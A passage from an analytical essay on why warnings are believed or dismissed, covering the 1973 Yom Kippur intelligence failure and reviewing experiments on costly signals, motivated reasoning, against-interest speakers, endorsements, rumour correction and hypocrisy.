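On these numbers, analysts would have been right to call war improbable in October, but Israel could still have had good reason to call up its reservists. They made up about four-fifths of its army, and calling them all up took at least a day. If being caught unprepared would do twenty times as much harm as a call-up that prevented it, even the 6 per cent in the last row of the table would justify a call-up.

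Israel's leaders thought they could wait, because military intelligence had promised them several days' notice of any attack. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

The model also has a serious flaw, because an alarm that deterred an attack looks exactly like a false one. According to Medzini, Sadat and Assad postponed their attack in the spring partly because of the Blue-White alert and partly because they hoped for results from a summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. If an Israeli alert always made Egypt call off its attack, a quiet ending would be equally probable whether or not Egypt was serious. Three quiet endings after three such alerts would then leave the probability that Egypt was serious at one half. If Israel had responded that strongly only to the third scare, the probability would have stayed at 1/5 instead of falling to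 1/9. The practical mistake would have been worse than the numerical one, because Israel would have concluded it could do without the alert that had protected it.

Sadat claimed instead in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the scare as part of a plan to mislead Israel. He had an interest in making a postponement look like a planned deception, so his account is not much more reliable than Medzini's. But if he was telling the truth, the model fails for another reason. A serious enemy that uses false alarms to tire its opponent will attack after far fewer than half of its mobilisations. If it attacks after one in ten, three mobilisations that end without an attack lower the probability that it is serious only from 50 to 42 per cent.

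The model also assumes that Egypt never changes. Suppose Israel had allowed a one in five chance that Egypt, if not serious in May, had become serious by October. The probability that Egypt was serious would then have risen from 1/9 to 13/45, or 29 per cent. The missiles, the bridging equipment left by the canal and Marwan's summer reports were all reasons to allow for such a change.

### Three explanations and the last week

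The simplest explanation of the surprise is that the Israelis had learned sensibly from past alarms. If so, they should have changed their minds when they saw signs that had not preceded the earlier alarms. Another explanation is that Egypt deceived them, in which case we would expect mistakes mainly where Egypt controlled what they could see.

In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003) proposed a psychological explanation based on the need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for a firm answer and a dislike of remaining in doubt. People with a strong need for closure settle on an answer early and then become closed to evidence against it. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argued that leading Israeli analysts had settled in this way on the view that an attack was unlikely. If so, the analysts would be expected to avoid looking for new information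 and to keep their view after other people had given it up.

Egypt's deception was thorough. It announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October and used it to explain why it was calling up reservists and moving ammunition to the canal. After the war Israel surveyed 4,000 Egyptian prisoners and found that only one had known on 3 October that the attack would come on the 6th, while 95 per cent had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. Most Egyptian officers thought they were taking part in an exercise, so their conversations would have sounded like one to anyone who intercepted them.

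But an exercise in Egypt could not explain what was happening in Syria, where aerial photographs showed 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier. Anti-aircraft missile batteries had increased from 2 in May to 31. On 3 October Shalev told Meir that Syria was probably afraid of an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. He also reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May. She thanked him for calming her down. His explanation was plausible, but it was the Israeli analysts' own inference.

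American agreement falsely reassured the Israelis, because Washington had largely adopted their assessment. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said in a remark published by the National Security Archive that the Americans "were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Egypt had not planned this, and Sadat complained about it afterwards. If Moscow would have evacuated families before half of all real attacks but during only one exercise in fifty, the evacuation would have raised the probability of war from 1/18 to 25/42, or about 60 per cent. Analysts could imagine other reasons for it, such as a new quarrel between Sadat and the Soviets. But Israel had also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets were leaving because they expected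 Egypt and Syria to attack. Israeli military intelligence still concluded on 5 October that the probability of war was low.

Zeira's conduct that week is the best evidence for a need for closure. On 1 October he refused to call up more analysts. He also kept a set of secret listening devices, known as the "special means", switched off. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, these devices had helped to show in May that the Egyptian exercise was only an exercise, and had convinced senior commanders that they would give at least 48 hours' notice of war. Someone who was learning from May would have turned them on again in October. Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that Dayan and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought the devices were already on. If so, they had a better excuse than Zeira, because they were reassured by the lack of a warning from devices that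 he knew were off.

Zeira had a less psychological reason not to use the devices, since using them risked revealing them to the Egyptians. The Agranat Commission called this caution exaggerated. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* quotes Bar-Joseph's own later view that Zeira's behaviour "is a mystery which is not likely to be fully solved". It is also hard to diagnose someone's need for closure from the decisions it is supposed to explain. The theory would be better supported if Zeira had shown the same habits in matters where he turned out to be right.

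### Marwan's last warning

In the early hours of 5 October, Marwan used the code word for war again and asked to see Zamir urgently. Rabinovich recounts in *Revealing the source* that Zeira telephoned Zamir the same night about the Soviet evacuation. Zamir flew to London to meet Marwan without first alerting Meir. Marwan had previously warned of attacks that did not happen, according to Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War*, which draws on declassified testimony by Zamir's assistant.

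When they met that evening, Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. According to the report sent to Meir's office, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, he put the chance of war at 99 per cent rather than 100 because Sadat could still change his mind at the last moment. He denied that this was a "political trick" and confirmed that the exercise was turning into the war, as an earlier report had said it might. When his questioner asked about the logic of starting a war now, Marwan agreed that there was none.

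Marwan also gave details that Israel could check. Egyptian warships had moved to Tobruk in Libya, and Egyptian airliners due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had gone to Benghazi without their passengers. He had helped to arrange both moves. A government might well mass troops to make a threat look real, but it would have little reason to hide its airliners for an exercise.

Meir heard the news at ten to four in the morning, and her advisers met just after eight. The Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) includes translated extracts from the minutes. "There were dates and talks," Meir said. "Is it different this time?" Zeira replied that it was different, but that Sadat had not given the order and might not do so. He thought Sadat knew he would lose and did not need a war. According to the Agranat Commission, Zeira had told the army before dawn to expect an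 attack at six that evening, so he seems to have passed on a warning that he still only half believed.

Others at the meeting had lived through the same false alarms as Zeira but changed their minds faster. Elazar called Marwan's message authentic and asked for 200,000 reservists. Dayan at first wanted only 50,000 to 60,000, because he feared the world would accuse Israel of starting the war, but Meir sided with Elazar. Learning from past false alarms can explain Meir's earlier doubts, since strong new evidence was enough to remove them. It does not explain Zeira's doubts, which Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski's account fits better.

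Zeira later blamed deception, claiming that Marwan had been a double agent. Defense News' *40 Years Later* reports that Zamir condemned Zeira for discrediting Marwan. Marwan did get the time of the attack wrong by four hours, which disrupted Israel's deployment along the canal. But Egypt had long planned to attack towards dusk, and its war minister agreed on two o'clock with the Syrians in Damascus only on 3 October, the day Marwan left for Libya. Marwan also suggested that Israel might prevent the attack by broadcasting what it knew of the plan, which an agent working for Sadat would hardly have done. The Mossad investigated him repeatedly and concluded that he was genuine.

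The war killed more than 2,500 Israelis and many more Egyptians and Syrians, although by its end Israeli troops were across the canal and within artillery range of Damascus. The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, but public anger soon forced both of them out. The commission was judging with hindsight, but its criticism of Elazar depends less on hindsight because it does not assume he should have predicted the war. The commission said he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week simply because the armies facing Israel were ready to attack and his own was not ready to stop them.

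## Experiments on how audiences read costly signals

Truman's officials in 1950 and Meir's in 1973 heard each warning only once, so nobody can say how they would have reacted if the same warning had cost the speaker more. Experimenters can test the effect of cost by giving similar groups of people the same story and changing only the cost. Most of these experiments ask ordinary people to judge signals between governments. They have found that a high cost usually makes a threat more credible, that a low cost often has no effect, and that people with different outlooks can react differently to the same cost.

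### Reassurance about Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to give up most of its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors, in return for relief from economic sanctions. Concessions like these are costly signals, because they would hurt a government that secretly wanted a bomb more than one that did not. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used the agreement in two survey experiments on the American public. They thought that a signal's cost depended on the observer as well as the signal, whereas most theorists had treated it as a property of the signal itself.

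The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attributed this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that suits their general outlook and dismiss information that does not. For example, an American who expects foreign governments to cheat might decide that Iran had lost nothing by giving up uranium because it could enrich more in secret.

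Iran was trying to calm its audience, while someone giving a warning is trying to alarm people. If the same mechanism applies to warnings, the people who feel safest, and so most need a warning, will also be the most likely to find fault with it. This is an extrapolation from experiments on reassurance and needs to be tested separately.

### Motivated reasoning and different priors

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion people want affects how they weigh the evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, a motivated reasoner gives a signal a higher likelihood ratio when it points to a welcome conclusion. An unbiased listener bases the ratio only on how often sincere and insincere speakers would send the signal.

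The gap between two people's opinions can widen even when neither is biased. Suppose one American thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Iran will keep its word, another thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, and both give Iran's concessions a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 67 per cent and the second to 14 per cent. The gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to 53, and the more trusting person moves about three times as far.

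Experimenters can allow for this by asking for probabilities and comparing the change in odds, which is threefold for both people. But people reasoning in good faith can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks an honest Iran would have made the concessions in 80 per cent of cases, and a cheating Iran in 20 per cent, gets a ratio of 4. Someone who puts the figure for a cheating Iran at 60 per cent gets only 1.3, and may simply be remembering that North Korea signed a nuclear agreement in 1994 and later built a bomb.

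A bias can also be invisible in the data. A man's dislike of Iran might make him halve the odds that it is honest, both before and after he hears about the concessions. If the evidence justified even odds at first, he would start at 1:2, and a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would take him to 3:2. He would have tripled his odds, as he should, so his answers would be identical to those of an unbiased person who started out more sceptical.

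To detect motivated reasoning, an experiment needs a case where Bayes' rule would have people trust welcome and unwelcome news equally. Michael Thaler created one in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). Participants answered factual questions about politics with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher, or lower, than their answer, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because they thought both directions equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more. They still trusted it more when the message favoured their political party.

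The Iran experiments could not separate the explanations in this way, because the participants already held their outlooks before taking part. People who distrust foreign governments probably also have lower priors and different ideas about what cheats will agree to. Kertzer and colleagues described their results only as consistent with motivated scepticism, and the results are also consistent with honest disagreement.

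### What senders pay and receivers notice

Costly signals can fail even when the audience has no political outlook to protect. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek had people play a signalling game for money, some online and others in a laboratory with participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He randomly made some senders more resolved than others and let senders pay to back up a threat. He set the payoffs so that, in theory, only the more resolved senders would pay, so receivers could tell the two groups apart.

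The resolved senders were more likely to pay, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Of the receivers who got a free threat, 51 per cent gave way to it online and 56 per cent in the laboratory. Receivers therefore gave free threats more weight than the theory allows.

This game controls for priors much better than a survey about Iran, because the experimenter decides how many senders are resolved. It does not entirely exclude motivated reasoning, since a receiver who wants to keep the prize would rather think that the sender is bluffing. But that wish should make receivers doubt free threats too, and about half of them gave way to those. A more likely explanation is that the payment is vivid to the sender who makes it, while the receiver has to work out what a different kind of sender would have done. If so, people who sacrifice something to give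 a warning may overestimate how much their audience will infer from the sacrifice.

The cost in that game was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Quek later tested larger ones. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Participants read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

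Quek randomly assigned each participant to one cost level and one of his four kinds of cost: sunk, tied hands (paid only if X backs down), installment (paid later) or reducible (recovered if X fights). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
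| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised a threat's credibility by 0.85 points compared with a free threat. If the cost had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments. Tying hands raised credibility by 0.46 points, which chance would produce about once in 29 experiments. Quek counted high installment costs as effective because they raised credibility more than low ones, but the evidence is weak, since they raised it only 0.35 points above a free threat, which could easily have been luck.

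For each of these three kinds, a threat with a low cost got a lower average rating than a free threat, though none of the three differences is statistically significant alone. When they are pooled using Stouffer's method, chance would produce a combined difference this large about 1 time in 18, which is suggestive but not firm evidence. James Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal can reveal weak resolve, because a determined sender would have paid more. Quek's participants could see that X could have paid 10 but chose 2. Audiences may also read a small sacrifice as a sign of weak resolve when they know the speaker could have given up more.

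Reducible costs were the exception, as credibility rose at each step. This is odd because, if Z refuses to withdraw, X loses nothing by fighting and loses the full cost by backing down, just as it does with tied hands. Unlike with tied hands, though, X has already paid the cost, and will not get it back if Z withdraws and there is no war. That could reasonably make the threat more convincing. Quek also suggested that, because people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, an audience may expect X to fight to get its money back.

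The first column of the table is a reason to treat all these results with caution. At a cost of 0, the four descriptions amount to the same threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. With about 140 people in each group, a difference of 1.34 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the wording must have affected the ratings, and it affected them more than the highest sunk cost did. Ratings for reducible costs also rose so steeply partly because they started lowest.

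Governments do send signals that are disruptive at the time but reduce the harm if war comes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from its base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that Khrushchev received the hospital report just before he wrote to propose a settlement, though he had also just received news that American forces were on high alert and a journalist's leak about a coming invasion.

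Quek left real countries, histories and military strength out of his scenario so that only the cost could affect the answers. This makes the effect easier to detect and probably larger than it would be in a real crisis. In *Research*, an annotated list of his publications, Kertzer summarises a 2023 article in which he, Ryan Brutger and others repeated several survey experiments with different amounts of detail. Telling participants that a situation was hypothetical did not substantially change the results, but adding context weakened the effects the experimenters were trying to measure.

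### Threats and concessions

Audiences may also need more proof of good intentions than of bad ones. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), Seok Joon Kim reported that Americans took even a small mobilisation as a sign of hostility, but did not take even a large withdrawal as a sign of goodwill. Kim attributed this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news.

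It is hard to judge when good and bad news are equally strong evidence. Suppose a country is as likely to be hostile as peaceful. If 40 per cent of hostile countries and 10 per cent of peaceful ones would mobilise a few troops, a small mobilisation raises the probability of hostility from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. A hostile country might also make a large withdrawal, because it can send the troops back later. If 20 per cent of hostile countries and 30 per cent of peaceful ones would do this, the withdrawal raises the probability of peaceful intentions from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. An unbiased listener would therefore react more strongly to the smaller move. An experimenter could test for bias by asking participants how often each kind of country would make each move, then checking whether their conclusions followed from their own answers.

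The disbelief of 1950 and 1973 is consistent with negativity bias, because a person can take a mobilisation as proof of bad intentions and still dismiss the threat that comes with it as a bluff. Washington already thought Beijing hostile, and Israel thought the same of Sadat. Both watched their enemy mass troops but doubted that it would choose to fight at that moment.

American officials in 1950 also had trouble seeing how threatening their own army looked from Beijing. In experiments published in 2024, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested whether members of the public in China and the United States do better when they try to see the other side's point of view. Doing so changed which policies people preferred, and often made them favour escalation over cooperation. Understanding that an opponent feels threatened can make its warnings more believable, but it can also make the opponent seem more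 dangerous.

### Politicians as the audience

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, reports a survey experiment on about ninety current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs, affected how resolved the politicians thought a country was, as they did for the public.

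The politicians still disagreed considerably about how credible the signals were. Their general attitudes to foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. This extends the finding about Iran beyond the mass public, but it has the same weakness, because researchers cannot randomly assign outlooks to politicians. A hawk and a dove might read the same mobilisation differently because they want to believe different things, or because they have drawn different lessons from past crises.

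Audiences also judge a signal by what they expect from that kind of sender. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), the same three political scientists asked Americans to judge countries that differed in several ways at once. People relied heavily on each country's military capabilities, stakes, signals and past behaviour, much as deterrence theorists would recommend. But they thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers. Some theorists had expected the reverse, because voters can punish a democratic leader who backs down.

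A later study by the same team suggests that this is an expectation about how democracies behave in crises, not a general belief that they are weak. Knesset members and six national samples from four democracies rated democracies more favourably in war than in the crises before war. Audiences may therefore doubt a democratic leader's threat until the fighting starts.

Tying hands also requires the audience to know what the sender's public will punish, which even people close to power can misjudge. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four colleagues compared 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with 13,687 members of the public, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. The professionals thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If they misread American voters, a foreign government is likely to have at least as much trouble estimating what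 an American president would lose by breaking a commitment.

### First impressions in groups

Leaders usually consult advisers when they interpret warnings. For *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes ran a large experiment in which people assessed an opponent's resolve either alone or in small groups. Groups initially rated the opponent as significantly more resolved than individuals did. They then changed their assessments less than individuals did when they received new information, including costly signals.

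A group may change its estimate less than an individual does without being more stubborn. If an individual starts at 50 per cent and a group at 70, and both give a signal a likelihood ratio of 2, the individual's estimate rises by 17 percentage points and the group's by only 12. The group may also have better reasons for its first estimate, because its members have already compared what they know. To show that discussion makes people closed-minded, experimenters would need to compare groups and individuals that start with the same estimate and the same amount of information.

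Slow updating is most dangerous when the first impression is wrong. The groups in the experiment first expected a resolved opponent, while Truman's and Meir's advisers expected one that would not fight. If real groups also hold on to their first assessments, advisers like these would need a stronger warning to change their minds as a group than each would need alone.

Making a group more diverse may not help much. In three earlier experiments, published by Kertzer, Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Wayne in 2022, groups with or without a leader were about as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. More diverse groups did about as well as similar-minded ones. These experiments did not test warnings, but discounting a message because of who sent it is close to what happened to Panikkar's report of Zhou's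 threat.

### How far the public can stand in for officials

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how political elites and the public make decisions. He based this on a meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both groups. He also studied 43 years of opinion surveys and found that many of the differences in the groups' political attitudes came from their make-up rather than from the elites' expertise. These findings address critics' frequent objection that survey participants' answers reveal little about officials because participants have no secret intelligence and no career at risk.

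This makes it reasonable to use samples of the public to test whether a cost tends to make a threat more credible. It gives less reason to trust the size of the effect in a real crisis, because officials who answer a survey are also reading a short invented story with nothing at stake. Zeira had years of intelligence about Egypt, a professional reputation that depended on his forecast, and a decision to make about secret listening devices. A survey would not reproduce those conditions even if generals answered it.

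Averages also hide differences between individuals, which matter most when only a few people decide. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Elazar and Zeira, the head of military intelligence, heard the same warning from Marwan, and only Elazar was convinced. An experiment that correctly predicted the average Israeli general's reaction would not have predicted which of the two men would be running military intelligence.

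## Experiments on speakers whose words do not fit their interests or conduct

Quek told his participants what each threat cost. In real life audiences aren't told, so they estimate the cost by comparing what speakers say with the speakers' interests and behavior. Speakers tend to gain credibility when they say something unexpectedly damaging to their own side, and to lose it when they act against their own advice. However, many of the measured effects are small or short-lived, and few of the experiments involve warnings of disaster.

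### Arguing against one's own interest

Speaking against interest means saying something that would harm the speaker if people believed it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the classic experiment on it in 1966. Participants read an argument about how tough the courts should be, from either a career criminal or a respected public official. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, he changed almost nobody's mind. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the result as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

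Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken asked in 1978 what people infer when a speaker takes an unexpected position. They distinguished two reasons to expect a slanted message. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a one-sided view of the facts, perhaps because of his background. A speaker with a reporting bias may know the facts but have a reason not to state them, such as wanting to please his audience. Participants read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment, after learning something that led them to expect either that position or the opposite one. The speech was more persuasive when it was unexpected, because participants then thought the facts had led him to his position. A candidate who told a sympathetic audience what it wanted to hear also seemed less sincere.

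In 1973, the Israeli analysts who thought King Hussein wanted to frighten Golda Meir into peace talks suspected him of a reporting bias. Shalev called Keniezer an alarmist, which accused him of something closer to a knowledge bias. Speaking against one's own interest does much more to dispel suspicion of a reporting bias than of a knowledge bias.

Richard Petty and three colleagues reported in 2001 that listeners examine arguments more closely when a speaker takes a position against his own interest. This scrutiny helps speakers with strong arguments but hurts those with weak ones, so a surprising warning with little evidence behind it may be less persuasive than the 1966 result suggests.

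### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In 1985, Randall Calvert gave a rational argument for listening to biased advisers. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, summarises Calvert's conclusion that an adviser's rejection of a policy he was expected to support could be "enough to reverse prior preferences".

In an invented example, a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a planned dam would be unsafe, and she will cancel it only if her estimate rises above 50 per cent. She asks an engineer to study the plans. If the dam is unsafe, the evidence will look very bad in 40 per cent of cases and slightly bad in another 40 per cent. If it is safe, the figures are 2 and 18 per cent.

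A neutral engineer objects whenever the evidence looks bad at all, which happens in 80 per cent of cases if the dam is unsafe and 20 per cent if it is safe. His objection has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the minister's estimate of the probability that the dam is unsafe from 10 per cent to 31, and she builds the dam anyway. An engineer who loves dams objects only when the evidence looks very bad, which happens in 40 per cent of cases if the dam is unsafe and 2 per cent if it is safe. His objection has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises her estimate from 10 per cent to 69, and she cancels the dam.

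The neutral engineer's advice is useless to this minister, because she would build the dam whatever he said. The enthusiast's approval lowers her estimate of the chance that the dam is unsafe only from 10 per cent to about 6, but his rare objections change her decision. He stays quiet about six in ten unsafe dams, so his silence should not reassure her. She also has to know which way he is biased.

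### Unexpected newspaper endorsements

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested a similar idea on the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They matched daily voter surveys to the dates of newspaper endorsements to compare each paper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate. The working paper (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used answers from 32,014 people, 12 per cent of whom answered after their newspaper's endorsement.

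In their model, a newspaper receives a noisy signal about which candidate is better. It endorses the Democrat if the signal is above a threshold p, which is higher for papers that lean to the right. Readers know the threshold but not the signal. An endorsement of the Democrat therefore tells them only that the signal was above p, and its credibility is the average size of such a signal:

credibility = φ(p) / [1 − Φ(p)]

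Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at p and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of p, so 1 − Φ(p) is the probability that the paper endorses the Democrat. Knight and Chiang estimated that probability from each paper's ownership and its readers' earlier preferences. In 2000 it was 90 per cent for the New York Times, which gives a credibility of about 0.2, and 35 per cent for the Denver Post, which gives about 1.06. The Denver Post's endorsement of Al Gore should therefore have moved its readers about five times as far as the New York Times's endorsement moved its own.

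| Newspaper (2000) | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Estimated share of readers persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |

The last column applies one estimated effect to every paper, so it does not show that the Denver Post itself persuaded 3.1 per cent of its readers. The evidence for the overall pattern is moderate. Knight and Chiang found an effect a little over twice its standard error when they weighted endorsements by credibility, but one small enough to be chance when they treated all endorsements alike. The weighted effect became weaker when they allowed each paper's readers to have their own trend in opinion, and it was not statistically significant for the 2000 election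 alone.

Something else, such as a candidate's visit to the city, could also have influenced both a newspaper and its readers. Knight and Chiang could not rule this out, but they found that many papers endorsed on the same Sunday before the election in both years, which suggests that local events did not usually determine when papers endorsed.

If readers adjust for bias in this way, a newspaper cannot win votes for its party by endorsing it every time. Expected endorsements persuade hardly anyone, while an occasional, surprising endorsement of the other party persuades many more, so the effects cancel out on average.

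### Republicans who denied the "death panels" rumour

In 2009 opponents of President Obama's health care reform spread a false rumour that elderly patients would have to discuss euthanasia with government officials, or appear before "death panels" that could deny them care. In May 2010, Berinsky tested who could best correct it. He randomly gave American adults one of several news stories or no story, then asked whether they believed the rumour. *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* reproduces the stories, which looked like ordinary newspaper reports.

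One story contained only the rumour. A second added a correction that quoted the American Medical Association and a large organisation for retired people. The other two also added a denial by a politician, the Republican senator John Isakson in one and the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer in the other. Isakson's denial went against his party's interest because the rumour was hurting a Democratic president.

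The table covers the 55 per cent of participants who passed both of the survey's attention checks. The last column covers only those who answered again about a week later.

| News story | Rejected the rumour | Supported the reform | Rejected the rumour a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 51% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 42% | 43% |
| With non-partisan correction | 60% | 46% | 51% |
| With Republican's denial added | 69% | 48% | 58% |
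| With Democrat's denial added | 60% | 37% | 53% |

The Republican's denial did best, but the evidence that it beat the Democrat's is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. Among all participants, attentive or not, 58 per cent rejected the rumour after the Republican's denial and 54 per cent after the Democrat's, which is not firm evidence of a difference either. Berinsky reasonably argues that inattentive people may not have noticed who was speaking, but most people who come across a warning in the news are not reading carefully either.

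The Republican's correction was the most effective among Democrats as well as Republicans. If people had just followed their own party, Democrats would have responded more to Blumenauer. These groups were too small for firm conclusions. In 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs similarly reported that Republicans who spoke up for climate science were the most persuasive at correcting misinformation about it.

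Isakson had helped to draft the provisions that the rumour distorted, so he was defending his own work and was an imperfect example of someone speaking against his interest. The two politicians' quotations also differed in wording. In 2014 Berinsky tested whether this mattered by giving 1,354 people the same quotations with the speakers switched, and found no significant difference in how strongly people thought the speaker rejected the rumour.

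After a week the advantage had faded, and participants who had read the Republican's denial were about as likely to reject the rumour as those who had read nothing. In a second experiment, in October 2010, the same denial again worked at first but had lost much of its advantage a month later. Berinsky thinks that repeating a rumour to deny it makes it more familiar, and that people mistake familiarity for truth.

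### Speakers who ignore their own advice

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) tested the effect of a speaker's conduct not matching his advice. They asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised his listeners to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone then asked about his own home. Each participant read one of two versions, chosen at random. In one, he had a modest house with a low energy bill, efficient appliances and a green electricity supplier. In the other, he had a large house with a high energy bill, and neither efficient appliances nor a green supplier.

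Participants rated the researcher on six statements, which Attari and colleagues combined into a credibility score from −1 to +1. His score averaged +0.51 with the modest house and +0.07 with the large one. In 2016, the same team had found +0.55 and 0.00 with the same kind of question. After adjusting for participants' other views, the team estimated an effect about a quarter smaller in the later study, perhaps because that study asked about policy before credibility. The later study replicated the earlier result, though the same researchers ran it and used a similar story.

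The score exaggerates the loss of trust, because one of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. Participants who disagreed with it were reporting what they had read. If everyone had gone from strongly agreeing with that statement to strongly disagreeing, the score would have fallen by 0.33, or three quarters of the difference. The real change in agreement must have been smaller, but another statement, that he had good reasons for his behaviour, was also about his conduct. His authority on climate science probably suffered less than the score suggests.

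*No One's Perfect*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that people in the 2016 study penalised researchers more for high energy use at home than for frequent flying, even though flying is a much bigger part of a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excused the flights as part of the job. If so, their reaction was sensible. A researcher who sincerely worries about the climate may still have to fly to conferences, so his flights are weak evidence of what he believes. High energy use at home is better evidence because his job does not require it.

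Attari and colleagues also tested whether reform helps. In March 2016 they gave 1,772 people a story about a researcher who had flown often or used a lot of energy at home. Depending on the version, he had since changed nothing, made some changes, or changed completely. The researcher who changed nothing scored about as low as high-footprint researchers had in the team's earlier study. Those who had reformed, even partly, scored about as high as researchers who had always had low footprints.

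Partial reform could take very little effort. In one version the researcher kept his large house but fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. A researcher who did not care about the climate might do the same to save money, so these changes were weak evidence that he cared. Participants seem to have rewarded him for moving in the right direction. They also learned about his past and his reform in the same paragraph, so none of them had time to distrust him first. The experiment shows that people forgive past conduct when they learn about the reform at the same time, but an audience that already feels deceived may be harder to win back.

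In a 2016 Indiana University press release, Shahzeen Attari urged climate researchers, including herself and her co-authors, to cut their own footprints. *No One's Perfect* later called that advice incomplete.

A 2018 article by Gordon Kraft-Todd and four colleagues examined what happens when conduct supports the message. It studied a campaign in which local volunteers promoted solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. Because volunteers chose whether to install, the successful ones may also have been keener or lived in sunnier and friendlier neighbourhoods. The team therefore ran survey experiments that randomly varied whether an imaginary volunteer had panels. Participants thought that a volunteer with panels believed in them more strongly, and this made participants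 more willing to install panels too. Buying solar panels costs far more than changing light bulbs, and it makes more sense for someone who believes they work.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

People often dislike hypocrites more than they dislike others who behave in the same way. In a 2017 article, *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jillian Jordan and three colleagues explained this by arguing that condemning a bad act implies that the speaker does not do it. On their account, a hypocrite gains a good reputation by deception, and people resent being misled.

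Experiments supported some unusual implications of this theory. Participants took condemning an act as better evidence of good conduct than directly claiming to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had lied outright about their conduct. But they did not harshly judge "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted to sometimes doing it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not soften participants' judgments, so general modesty cannot explain the result.

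Yet the climate researcher with the large house admitted it as soon as someone asked, and still lost credibility. His admission may have come too late, after he had spent the talk telling others to use less energy. The two teams also measured different things. Jordan's participants judged people's moral character, while most of Attari's questions concerned whether the researcher was sincere, competent and consistent. An admission removes the false claim to good conduct but does not explain why the researcher ignores his own advice, so an audience may still suspect that he does not believe it.

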